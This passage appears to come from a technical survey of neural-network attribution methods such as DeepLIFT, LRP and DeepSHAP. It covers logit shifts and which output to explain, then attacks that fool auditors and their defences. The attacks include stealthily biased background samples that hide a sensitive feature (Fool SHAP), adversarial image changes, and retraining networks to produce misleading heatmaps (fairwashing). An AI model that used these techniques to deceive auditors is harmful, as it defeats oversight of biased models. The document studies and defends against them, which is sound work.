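These gains are large, but the shift may not explain them. Gairola and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis. Under cross-entropy, each example's updates to the class weights sum to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the average class weight at its initial value, which is usually close to zero. Ordinary training would then create little shift in the last layer, and the better maps would have to come from some other effect of training with binary cross-entropy. Subtracting the class mean from the old maps would be a simple test of the hypothesis.

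A language model's logits can have a large unintended shift. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) used AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, to explain GPT-2's next-word predictions. GPT-2's logits for the predicted word are around −100. LRP divides up the logit itself, so the relevances summed to a negative number in 99.5% of the examples, and the map was inverted.

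The test blanks out the words of a sentence one after another, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. The probability of the predicted word should fall faster when the most relevant words go first. When AttnLRP explained the raw logit, this happened for only 6% of the sentences, below the 50% expected by chance. Subtracting the average logit over the whole vocabulary from the raw logit, which amounts to DeepLIFT's correction, raised the share to 99% of 300 sentences.

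This is the clearest evidence that the correction can matter in a network nobody tampered with. Even without the correction, DeepLIFT might have been less affected by the offset, because any part of the offset that is the same for the input and the reference cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

### Rivals and vanishing gradients

Subtracting the mean removes the shared term but gives all the other classes equal weight, however improbable they are. Suppose x₁ adds 3 to the logits of classes A and B and nothing to the logit of class C, which has negligible probability. The mean contribution is 2, so the corrected value for A is 1, even though x₁ does not affect the relative probability of A and B, the only likely classes.

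The gradient of the probability weights the rivals by how likely they are. Differentiating softmax gives

∂p_A/∂x = p_A(1 − p_A) · [∂z_A/∂x − Σₛ αₛ ∂zₛ/∂x]

where the sum runs over the other classes and αₛ = pₛ/(1 − p_A) is the share of class s in their total probability. The weights αₛ sum to 1, so any t cancels inside the brackets. In the example, B has nearly all the weight and x₁ receives 3 − 3 = 0.

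Wang and Wang proposed this weighted contrast in 2022. In a replication, *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) compared it with ordinary logit explanations and with subtracting the class mean. On nine networks, they changed the pixels of ImageNet pictures very slightly in the direction each explanation indicated. Changes based on the ordinary and mean-subtracted gradients raised the target class's logit, while changes based on the weighted contrast raised its probability and the network's accuracy.

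They also used a network that distinguishes 200 kinds of birds, and chose pictures for which the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. On average, the second class had 28.8% of the top two classes' combined probability. They kept only the regions that Grad-CAM marked as positive evidence for the second class and blurred the rest. The second class's share rose to 46.1% when Grad-CAM explained the logit and to 75.9% when it explained the probability. The heatmaps with the mean subtracted looked almost the same as the ordinary ones. With that many classes, the average contribution is usually small, so subtracting it changes little unless the network has a large shared term.

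The drawback of explaining probabilities is the factor p_A(1 − p_A), which makes the gradient almost vanish when the network is most confident. At a probability of 0.999, the factor is about 0.001. It doesn't change the relative sizes of the scores within one picture, but it makes pictures hard to compare, and rounding errors can dominate the scores when it is extremely small. The log-probability has the factor 1 − p_A instead, and the log odds, log(p_A/(1 − p_A)), have no such factor. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) makes the same comparison for methods that trace a language model's answer back to its training examples, and notes that log odds preserve the signal from confident predictions.

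| Explained output | Does t cancel? | Factor on the gradient | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | No | None | No other class |
| Logit of A minus the class mean | Yes | None | All classes equally |
| Logit of A minus logit of B | Yes | None | Class B |
| Log odds of A | Yes | None | Rivals, weighted by probability |
| Log-probability of A | Yes | 1 − p_A | Rivals, weighted by probability |
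| Probability of A | Yes | p_A(1 − p_A) | Rivals, weighted by probability |

The last three rows differ only by a factor, so they give proportional maps for any method that uses the gradient only at the input. This explains why Grad-CAM maps for probabilities and log-probabilities were barely distinguishable in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023). The maps differed for a related method that adds up gradients along a path from a reference, because the factor changes from point to point.

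An output in which t cancels can still be manipulated in other ways. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a tiny, rapidly oscillating term to the log-probability can greatly change its gradient. A term of size 0.001 that oscillates 10,000 times faster than an ordinary sine wave can change the gradient by up to 10. This manipulation affects integrated gradients and DeepLIFT less. If each feature has its own oscillating term, their attributions depend on the difference in that term between the input and the reference, which is at most 0.002. DeepLIFT can still be affected more strongly when a neuron is so close to its reference activation that the program uses the derivative.

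### Which output works best in practice

Softmax is harder to handle with DeepLIFT and LRP than with gradients. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule applies to functions of one number, but softmax takes all the logits at once. With two classes, the probability of A is the sigmoid of z_A − z_B, so DeepLIFT's attributions for the probability equal its attributions for the logit difference, multiplied by a constant. With more classes, a user can combine the attribution maps for the logits using the weights αₛ, but the combined attributions generally won't sum to the change in the probability or the log odds.

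Newer methods differ in which output they explain. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) explains logits, because the gradient of softmax vanishes for confident predictions and any error at that step would spread through the whole network. *IG-Lens* (2026) computes integrated gradients through the softmax, so that the contributions of a transformer's layers sum exactly to the change in probability.

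A logit difference is the simplest option when the user has a particular rival class in mind, and researchers who study language models often use one. It cancels t for DeepLIFT and for LRP with the zero rule, and needs no softmax. Shrikumar and colleagues used it in their test on MNIST digits. To turn an 8 into a 3, they subtracted each pixel's score for "3" from its score for "8", erased up to 157 of the highest-scoring pixels (a fifth of the image), and measured how far the log odds moved towards the new digit. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel did best among the methods that work backward through the network. A shared shift could not have affected the result, because both the scores and the measurement used differences between classes.

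Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities for gradient methods, except those affected by vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, which may do better with logits. Methods that follow a path from a reference, such as integrated gradients, can use probabilities because the path passes through points where the network is less confident.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) found nearly the reverse in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They trained image classifiers to predict a chosen class whenever a picture contained a certain watermark, so a good explanation of that prediction should highlight the watermark. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the same pixels from the clean picture and checked whether the network still predicted the chosen class. They also measured how much of the watermark the highest-scoring pixels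 covered.

Grad-CAM and a similar method tended to do better explaining probabilities, while integrated gradients and its relatives did better explaining logits. Methods based on the gradient at the input varied on the first measure but located the watermark better with logits. The difference between the two outputs shrank as the number of classes grew.

Yang and colleagues tested which output helps a method find a watermark. They did not add a shared term to the logits, so their benchmark doesn't measure which output is harder to manipulate, which is the concern behind the theoretical advice. They also left out DeepLIFT and LRP, on the grounds that some methods fail requirements such as completeness and giving equivalent networks the same attributions. In ordinary image classifiers, however, DeepLIFT satisfies completeness and often agrees with integrated gradients. It may therefore also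 perform better with logits, but the benchmark did not test it.

Yang and colleagues also tried explaining the weighted contrast between classes, which cancels the shared term. For integrated gradients and related methods, this worked about as well as explaining the better of the two ordinary outputs.

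## Background data: hiding a feature by choosing the comparison group

A single reference gives no attribution to a feature whose value is the same in the input and the reference. Researchers therefore usually compute attributions against many references, called the background data, and average them. The background data is often a random sample of the training data, although the genomics studies used shuffled copies of the input sequence.

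Averaging makes the result depend less on any one reference, but whoever picks the background data can use it to make a feature look unimportant without changing the model.

### DeepSHAP and expected gradients

**DeepSHAP** runs DeepLIFT once for each reference and averages the results:

Rᵢ(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ Rᵢ(x, x′ⱼ)

where n is the number of references and Rᵢ(x, x′ⱼ) is feature i's DeepLIFT attribution with the j-th reference. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the method with only one reference, the average input. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, corrected this. They proved that the Shapley values for a whole background are the average of the Shapley values for each single reference.

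Averaging DeepLIFT attributions over several references gives the same result as using the average reference for a linear model, but not in general. For the neuron ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) at the input (2, 1), DeepLIFT gives (1.5, 1.5) with the reference (0, 0) and (0, 2) with the reference (2, 0). DeepSHAP with both references averages these attributions to get (0.75, 1.75). DeepLIFT with the average reference, (1, 0), gives (1, 2).

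DeepSHAP only approximates Shapley values. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes DeepSHAP's estimates as biased, because DeepLIFT approximates each part of the network separately and combines the results with its chain rule.

**Expected gradients**, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors and expected gradients*, average integrated gradients over the background data. Computing a full integral for every reference would be slow. Instead, the program repeatedly draws a random reference x′ and a random number α between 0 and 1, computes

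(xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂S/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))

and averages the results. On 18 benchmark measures with synthetic data, expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17, mostly by small margins.

With many references, completeness means that the attributions sum to the output minus the average output over the references. Koenen and Wright explain this for expected gradients, and it also holds for DeepSHAP whenever DeepLIFT is complete for each reference.

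Averaging over many references reduces the blind spot for the reference colour. Chen and colleagues explained a classifier of small colour photographs with DeepLIFT, using a black reference, and with DeepSHAP, using 1,000 random training images as references. Dark parts of the photographs received little attribution with the black reference, even where they looked important. They received much more with the random images, because a black pixel differed from most of its reference values.

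### What averaging leaves to the user

The user must still decide how many references to use and whom or what they should represent. The first decision is easier, because more references reduce the effect of chance. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) explained a network that predicts deaths in intensive care. They drew 100 random sets of references, or backgrounds, of each size and compared the DeepSHAP results. For age, the variance of the attributions fell from 153 with 100 references to 11 with 1,000. The software's documentation suggests using 100.

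Feature rankings were less stable than one might expect from the attributions. When Yuan and colleagues divided the ranked features into quarters, each quarter contained mostly the same features from one background to the next. The order within the quarters still varied considerably, even with 1,000 references. The most and least important features kept their ranks better than those in the middle.

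Whatever the size of the background sample, one must still choose which population to draw it from. In the hospital data only 8.8% of patients died, so a random background consists mostly of survivors. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models with SHAP*, compared such a background with one in which half the patients had died. The ranking of features changed somewhat, but the most and least important ones stayed much the same. Several odd points in the plots also disappeared, such as an attribution for age that went against the general trend.

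Liu and colleagues argue that a background dominated by survivors probably exaggerates the attributions for patients who died. That seems too strong. Attributions are complete with either this background or a balanced one. The first shows how a patient differs from a typical patient, and the second shows how the patient differs from an even mixture of survivors and patients who died.

A narrower comparison group can remove a feature from the explanation. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) explains a network's estimate of a 74-year-old man's risk of dying within 15 years. His age and sex contributed heavily when the comparison group was the general population. When the group was limited to older men, his sex contributed nothing, his age contributed less and his physical activity contributed much more.

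Chen and colleagues recommend choosing comparison groups by features that people cannot change, such as age and sex. This makes sense for a doctor, who wants to know what sets a patient apart from similar patients. An auditor looking for sex discrimination needs a comparison group that includes the other sex, because comparing men only with men guarantees that sex receives no attribution.

A published explanation should therefore state which background it used. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) defines its background as the training records labelled benign. A reader then knows that an attribution explains how a suspicious connection differs from ordinary traffic.

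### Hiding a feature in a simple score

Suppose a lender scores applicants by the formula

income + 3·male

where "male" is 1 for men and 0 for women. A woman with an income of 5 has a score of 5. Because the score is linear, DeepSHAP, expected gradients and exact Shapley values all give each feature its weight times its distance from the background average. The lender can change the result by choosing different people for the background:

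| Background | Average income | Share of men | Average score | Income's attribution | Attribution of "male" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 6 | 0.5 | 7.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Fewer men | 6 | 0.1 | 6.3 | −1 | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| Fewer men, higher incomes | 7.2 | 0.1 | 7.5 | −2.2 | −0.3 | −2.5 |

Being a woman accounts for most of the applicant's shortfall when the background is all applicants. The attribution to being a woman falls by 80% when the background contains few men, although the formula still subtracts 3 points from every woman.

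In the second row, the total has changed from −2.5 to −1.3, so an auditor who knows that the average score is 7.5 can see that the background is unrepresentative. In the third row, the lender has avoided this by adding people with higher incomes, which brings the total back to −2.5. Low income now appears to explain most of the shortfall. The auditor would have to look at the people in the background, not just their scores, to notice how few of them are men.

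### A sample that passes the auditor's tests

*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea into an attack that works even when the auditor tests the sample. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) classes such attacks as data poisoning. They change only the data used to compute the explanation, whereas other attacks alter the model or the input being explained.

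In the scenario, an auditor gets the model's scores for everyone in the company's data and finds that one group, say women, scores lower than men. The company replies that the gap comes from legitimate features associated with sex. To test this, the auditor asks for a sample of women to explain and a sample of men as the background. The company chooses both samples for privacy reasons. The auditor then averages the attributions over all pairs of a woman and a man, and these averages sum to the gap between the two groups' average scores.

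The company draws the women at random but selects the men. Every reference is now a man, so the company cannot reduce the share of men as in the lending example. With an additive score, "male" would receive −3 against every reference, and the attack would fail. The attack can work only if the effect of sex in the model depends on other features.

Consider a score that gives 3 points to anyone who is male or owns a home. A woman without a home scores 0, and every man scores 3:

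| Man used as the reference | His score | Attribution of "male" | Attribution of home ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not own a home | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Owns a home | 3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

These are Shapley values. The average attribution of "male" is −2.25 if half the men own homes, but −1.5 if the company supplies only homeowners. No test of the scores can detect this selection, because all the men have the same score.

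For real data, the company first computes φⱼ, the sensitive feature's average attribution when man j is the only reference. It then gives each man a weight ωⱼ, which is his probability of being drawn. With a large sample, the sensitive feature's attribution approaches Σⱼ ωⱼφⱼ. When this attribution is negative, the company chooses the weights that minimize

−Σⱼ ωⱼφⱼ + λ · W

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the original and the reweighted distributions of scores. It measures how far scores would have to move, in total, to turn one distribution into the other. A large λ keeps the scores realistic, and a small λ hides more of the sensitive feature.

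The company tries many values of λ. For each one, it draws 100 samples and runs the two tests it expects the auditor to use. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions of scores, and the Wald test compares averages. The company keeps the weights that hide the feature most while fewer than 10% of the samples fail.

Laberge and colleagues carried out 46 attacks on neural networks, random forests and boosted trees, with samples of 200 people or communities:

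| Dataset | Prediction | Sensitive feature | Median fall in its attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Reoffending within two years | Race | About 90% |
| Adult Income | Income above $50,000 | Gender | About 50% |
| Marketing | Subscribing to a bank deposit | Age | About 90% |
| Communities and Crime | Crime below the median rate | Whether at least 90% of residents are white | About 50% |

The auditor's tests consistently missed the manipulation because they examined only the scores, which the attack was designed to keep realistic. On honestly drawn samples, the tests raised false alarms about as often as intended, at most 5% of the time.

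After the attack, the attributions still sum to roughly the same gap between the groups, so whatever the sensitive feature loses must go to other features. Hiding several features at once is difficult. In preliminary tests on Adult Income, Laberge and colleagues tried to hide gender together with marital status and relationship, which can both reveal gender. They greatly reduced two of the three attributions, but the third stayed about the same or became slightly more negative.

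### Whether the attack works on DeepSHAP

Laberge and colleagues did not test DeepSHAP. They used SHAP's exact method for COMPAS and Adult Income, and its method for decision trees for the other two datasets. The attack's formula also applies to DeepSHAP, because DeepSHAP also averages attributions over single references. The company would only have to compute each φⱼ with DeepLIFT. The formula applies to expected gradients for the same reason.

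The size of the effect could differ greatly, though, because DeepLIFT's attributions depend on the network's structure. The next table gives the DeepSHAP attribution of "male" for three networks that all compute the home-ownership score. The attributions for the last two use 0 as the slope of a ReLU at exactly 0.

| Network | Half the men own homes | Only homeowners |
|---|---|---|
| 3 − 3·ReLU(1 − male − owner) | −2.25 | −1.5 |
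| 3·owner + 3·ReLU(male − owner) | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3·male + 3·ReLU(owner − male) | −3 | −3 |

Selecting homeowners reduces the attribution by a third in the first network, hides it completely in the second and has no effect in the third. So the published figures of 50% and 90% are not reliable estimates for DeepSHAP.

### Defences

The most direct defence is for the auditor to draw the background at random from the full data, so that the company cannot weight the sample. The company could still remove or alter records before the draw, but it can be made to use cryptographic commitments, short codes that no longer match if someone later changes the data. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) has clients give the auditor commitments to their queries so that the company cannot alter the recorded queries before the audit. A company could similarly commit to its whole dataset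 before the auditor picks random row numbers, although this would not show whether the company had manipulated the data before committing to it.

If the company must choose the sample, the auditor can demand a larger one and test more than the scores. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, studied how much this helps. They manipulated a fairness measure instead of attributions. The measure is the rate of favourable decisions in the worse-off group divided by the rate in the better-off group, and a common legal threshold for it is 0.8. The researchers looked for samples that raised this ratio while passing seven tests, some of which also compared people's other features.

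| Dataset | True ratio | Highest undetected ratio, 10% sample | Highest undetected ratio, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| US income survey | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Simulated bank fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Doubling the sample greatly limited manipulation, but on two of these datasets a company could still reach the threshold. Lafargue and colleagues recommend that auditors keep control of the sample where possible, and otherwise combine large samples with several tests. It is not known how well the same tests would detect a background chosen to hide an attribution.

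An auditor who can query the model can run a simpler check that needs no background data. In Laberge and colleagues' scenario, the auditor can change the sensitive feature of each woman in the sample, keep her other features fixed, and see whether her score changes. For the woman without a home, the score rises from 0 to 3. The check has to cover many people, because a woman who owns a home would score 3 either way. It can also create unlikely combinations, such as a man recorded as a wife, and it misses discrimination through related features.

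Controlling the sample does not prevent every manipulation. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a vendor who prepares the data before the auditor sees it. The vendor can make a continuous feature such as age appear less important by grouping its values into ranges, even though the auditor computes the explanation independently.

Cryptographic proofs can address part of the problem. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. The paper's fairness measure uses the model's parameters and some aggregated information about the inputs, so there is no specific dataset to select. *ExpProof* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to explanations. However, proving that a program computed an explanation correctly would not prove that the background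 data was representative.

A company could also pass the audit and then deploy a different model. In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculate how much unfairness the company could add if the new model had to agree with the old one only on the people the auditor had checked. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and changing the decisions for 1,000 of these 2,000 people would widen the gap in favourable decisions. If the auditor checks 200 people, the company can still widen the gap by 80 percentage points. This worst case assumes the company can choose any decision for everyone the auditor didn't check. In experiments with actual classifiers, the increase was smaller, but larger audits did not eliminate it.

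## Altered images and retrained models: attacks on DeepLIFT and relevance propagation

A company that picks its own background data changes the reference without changing the model or the applicant's data. An attacker can instead keep the reference fixed and change the input or the network's weights. These attacks help to show how much of the weakness comes from the reference. If a DeepLIFT map changes while the reference stays the same, and the plain gradient, which has no reference, changes too, then the choice of reference can't be the main cause.

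### Small changes to the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, attacked DeepLIFT by changing only the image. Their attacker knows the network and may change every pixel by at most 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that a small classifier labelled correctly. They explained the logit of the predicted class with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule. The last two methods used the dataset's average colour as a fixed reference.

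One version of the attack lowered the scores of the pixels that had mattered most, and another moved the heatmap's centre as far as possible from its original position. A third shifted the scores towards a chosen area, and in one photograph of a truck it moved the focus of all three heatmaps to a cloud above. The predicted class never changed, and the network's confidence hardly changed.

When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each pixel by 8 levels, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 with any of the three methods. This figure overstates the visible damage, because the heatmaps kept much the same overall shape, whereas the deliberate attacks changed the shape as well. Integrated gradients were the hardest to attack, on both ImageNet and the smaller pictures of CIFAR-10. In a separate test on 100 photographs, the attack also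 worked on deep Taylor decomposition, the theory behind many LRP rules.

The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image. The two results differ because the network is fragile, so Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that the methods are broken. The same is true of DeepLIFT, whose maps for both images are complete.

### Copying another picture's explanation

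Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, chose the misleading explanation in advance. They drew random pairs of ImageNet photographs and altered one until its heatmap resembled the other's. A picture of a dog, for example, received the heatmap of a cat. They did this 100 times for each of six methods, including gradient×input, integrated gradients, PatternAttribution and LRP. The classification stayed the same every time, and the median change in the network's output was about 0.001. Results were similar for three other networks.

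The attacker again controlled only the image. Integrated gradients used a fixed reference of zero. The LRP rules were also fixed (z⁺ in the upper layers and zᴮ for the pixels), but their root points depend on each neuron's input, so they changed with the image.

Attacks can change LRP's z⁺ maps even though these maps hardly depend on the class being explained, because they still depend on the activations in the lower layers, which small changes to many pixels can alter. The maps change gradually rather than in jumps, but this gives little protection because a gradual change can still be steep.

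Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to curvature. All the images that produce the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to this surface at every point. The more sharply the surface bends, the more the gradient turns as the image moves along it. For example, a step of 0.1 along a circle of radius 1 turns the perpendicular by about 6 degrees, but the same step along a circle of radius 0.1 turns it by about 57 degrees.

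In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at corners, and the gradient jumps at each corner. To get a bound, Dombrowski and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^βz)

As β increases, softplus gets closer to ReLU and bends more sharply at zero. The direction of the gradient provably changes by at most β · C · d, where d is the distance travelled along the surface and C depends on the weights. The proof covers only the gradient, but in experiments smoothing the network also made LRP maps harder to manipulate.

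### Why a finite difference does not protect a deep network

DeepLIFT was designed to avoid the gradient's jumps, and at a single ReLU it usually does. Suppose a neuron's input is 2 on the reference, and altering the image lowers its input there from 0.01 to −0.01. The gradient drops from 1 to 0, but the Rescale multiplier falls only from 1 to 0.995.

How much protection this gives depends on the reference. If the neuron's input on the reference, z′, is −0.001 instead of 2, the same small change takes the multiplier from 0.91 to 0. In general, the multiplier can change by up to 1/|z′| for each unit of change in z. At z′ = 0, the multiplier again jumps between 0 and 1 when z crosses zero. This happens at every ReLU in a network without biases when the reference is all zeros, which is the case where DeepLIFT equals gradient×input. Attributions should therefore be easier to attack when the reference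 leaves many neurons near their thresholds. Ghorbani and colleagues used only one reference per dataset, so we cannot tell from their results how much the choice of reference matters in practice.

Removing the jumps is not enough in any case, because a network can add up many tiny changes. Consider

y = ReLU(x₁ − s) + ReLU(x₂ + s − 1)

where s is the sum of 50 pixels. Let x₁ and x₂ both be 1. The output is then 1 for any s between 0 and 1. On the reference, x₁ and x₂ are 0 and each of the 50 pixels is 0.01. DeepLIFT gives:

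| Value of each of the 50 pixels | Output | x₁ | x₂ | The 50 pixels together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Changing 50 pixels by 0.02 each moves all of x₁'s attribution to x₂. The output and the reference stay the same, and the attributions never jump. Integrated gradients give the same attributions because this network has only one hidden layer. The plain gradient is steadier here. It is 1 for both x₁ and x₂ while s is between 0 and 1, and jumps only when s leaves that range and one of the neurons switches off.

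DeepLIFT's multipliers can change even while the input stays away from points where a neuron switches on or off, although *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) treats them as fixed there. In the example, both neurons stay on between the first and last rows, but their multipliers change because each neuron's distance from its reference value changes.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives an attacker 150,528 values to change, far more than 50 pixels would. If a neuron weights them all equally and its squared weights sum to 1, changing every value by 3% of its range can change the neuron's input by about 12. Ghorbani and colleagues use this kind of calculation to explain why large inputs are fragile. But their example has a single neuron, so every pixel's score changes by the same factor and the pixels' relative importance stays the same. To mislead someone about which pixels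 matter, an attacker needs at least two neurons whose shares change relative to each other, as in the table.

### DeepLIFT, LRP and gradients in the same test

Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, attacked DeepLIFT, LRP, the plain gradient, gradient×input and guided backpropagation under the same conditions. Their attacker had no access to the weights and used only the network's outputs and heatmaps, with up to 50,000 queries per picture. They tested 100 pairs of pictures on each of four networks and measured how close each altered picture's heatmap came to the target heatmap.

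The plain gradient was the easiest to manipulate. On the Inception network, DeepLIFT, LRP and gradient×input were about equally hard to manipulate. Guided backpropagation was the most robust on some of the networks, but this is a doubtful merit because its maps change little even when random numbers replace the weights.

These comparisons are rough because the distance to the target depends partly on how different the two heatmaps were initially, and Vitrack Tamam and colleagues note that heatmaps closer to the target did not always look more convincing. Still, the results give no sign that DeepLIFT's explicit reference makes it more robust than gradient×input. Integrated gradients were not part of this test, but they were more robust than DeepLIFT in the experiments of Ghorbani and colleagues, probably because they average the gradients at 100 points between the reference and the image,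 while DeepLIFT uses only those two endpoints.

Newer networks still have this problem. *eXIAA* (2025) tests an image attack on plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, using a ResNet and a vision transformer. The attack changed the transformer's predictions less than the ResNet's, but the transformer's explanations were no more stable.

### Retraining the network to mislead LRP

An attacker who controls the weights can mislead users about every picture at once. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, imagine a developer who finds that a model is biased and hides the bias instead of fixing it. They trained a network to predict income, and LRP gave high importance to race and sex. After further training, LRP no longer did, although accuracy was essentially unchanged.

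Their main experiments used three ImageNet classifiers. They continued training each one with an added loss term that rewarded misleading heatmaps, without changing the images or the attribution methods. For LRP, which has no reference for the user to set, they used a composite of the epsilon and alpha-beta rules and measured success on heatmaps at a late layer rather than at the pixels.

In one version of the attack, the heatmap had to highlight the frame of every picture, whatever the picture showed. The table gives the share of 10,000 new pictures on which this succeeded when the training targeted LRP:

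| Network | LRP | Grad-CAM | Plain gradient | Top-1 accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 87.5% | 0.8% | 66.8% | 72.4%, 71.8% |
| ResNet50 | 83.2% | 42.1% | 81.1% | 76.1%, 73.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 26.6% | 35.7% | 88.2% | 74.4%, 72.5% |

Across all versions of the attack, top-1 accuracy fell by around 2 percentage points and top-5 accuracy by around 1 point. The largest fall was the 3.1 points for ResNet50 shown in the table.

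The attack on LRP often carried over to the plain gradient. Heo and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that LRP, Grad-CAM and the plain gradient all use gradient information in some form, which supports the view that LRP shares much of its weakness with gradients. But this can't be the whole explanation, because networks trained in the same way to mislead Grad-CAM misled LRP on fewer than 6% of the pictures. Another version of the attack, which swapped the explanations for "African elephant" and "fire truck", succeeded against LRP about 95% of the time on VGG19 and never on DenseNet121.

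Heo and colleagues checked whether retraining had changed the evidence a network used, in which case the new heatmaps would be correct. They ran a deletion test on a DenseNet121 that they had trained to mislead Grad-CAM. Deleting the pixels that the original heatmap ranked highest hurt the retrained network as much as the original one. Deleting the pixels that the new heatmap ranked highest hurt the retrained network less than deleting random pixels did. The network was therefore still using much the same evidence. Heo and colleagues did not report this check for LRP.

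### Changing the network where there are no data

Heo and colleagues' attack reduces the network's accuracy somewhat. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove that an attacker can in principle avoid this loss. Realistic inputs occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs, called the data manifold. Most random arrangements of pixels, for instance, don't look like anything. Training determines the network's output on the manifold but not how the output changes in directions that lead away from it, so an attacker can choose those slopes freely. This manipulation preserves the outputs only for realistic inputs, unlike adding a common term to every logit, which preserves the probabilities for all inputs.

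They illustrate the idea with a bank that scores applicants by

0.9·gender + 0.1·income

where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The bank adds a third feature, taxes, which are always 40% of income. It then adds 1,000·(0.4·income − taxes) to the formula. This term is zero for every real applicant, so no score changes, but the weights become 0.9, 400.1 and −1,000.

The next table shows the attributions for the score of a man with an income of 0.5 and taxes of 0.2 (on a rescaled range). Because the formula is linear, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agree in every row, and gradient×input gives the same values as the first row.

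| Reference | Original formula (gender, income, taxes) | Altered formula (gender, income, taxes) |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | (0.9, 0.05, 0) | (0.9, 200.05, −200) |
| A woman with income 0.3 and taxes 0.12 | (1.8, 0.02, 0) | (1.8, 80.02, −80) |
| A woman with the same income and taxes | (1.8, 0, 0) | (1.8, 0, 0) |

In the first two rows, the altered formula makes gender look negligible next to the financial features. A realistic reference does not prevent this, because it guarantees only that the attributions have the same total for both formulas, not that the total is divided among the features in the same way. The reference in the last row exposes the role of gender because its financial features match the input's and so receive no attribution. But an auditor would need to suspect gender already to choose this reference, and it would hide any real effect of income.

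With an unrealistic reference, such as an all-zero input that does not represent a DNA sequence, the attacker can also change the reference output, and therefore the total that DeepLIFT divides among the inputs.

The theorem covers the plain gradient, gradient×input and LRP with the epsilon rule in ReLU networks. In experiments, Anders and colleagues also attacked integrated gradients and LRP with the z⁺ rule, but they did not test DeepLIFT. They retrained image classifiers so that the heatmap for every picture showed the number 42. The heatmaps' similarity to this target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The networks retrained to mislead LRP lost 0.02 percentage points of accuracy on MNIST, 0.04 on pictures of clothing and 0.4 on CIFAR-10.

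### Smoothing and curvature penalties

The bound on the gradient suggests reducing β as a simple defence. Dombrowski and colleagues kept the original ReLU network for predictions but computed the explanations with softplus and a β of around 1. For manipulated pictures, this largely restored the original heatmaps with all six methods, including LRP. SmoothGrad worked about as well, but averaging over noisy copies took 10 to 50 times as many passes through the network. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed explanation directly, though this was considerably harder. A smoothed explanation also describes a slightly different network from the one that makes the predictions.

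SmoothGrad also made retraining attacks harder. Heo and colleagues could produce convincingly misleading SmoothGrad maps only by lowering the model's top-5 accuracy by around 10 percentage points.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, doubt that smoothing is enough, because earlier attacks succeeded on networks that already used softplus. But the amount of smoothing matters, and Dombrowski and colleagues used β values of 10 to 100 for most of their attacks, which makes softplus almost as sharp as ReLU.

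Tang and colleagues instead train the network to keep its output constant when a picture changes in a direction at right angles to its explanation. They tested this on pictures of clothing, using an attack that could change each pixel by up to 8% of its range. About 70% of the most important pixels stayed among the most important after the attack, compared with 48% in a network that only used softplus.

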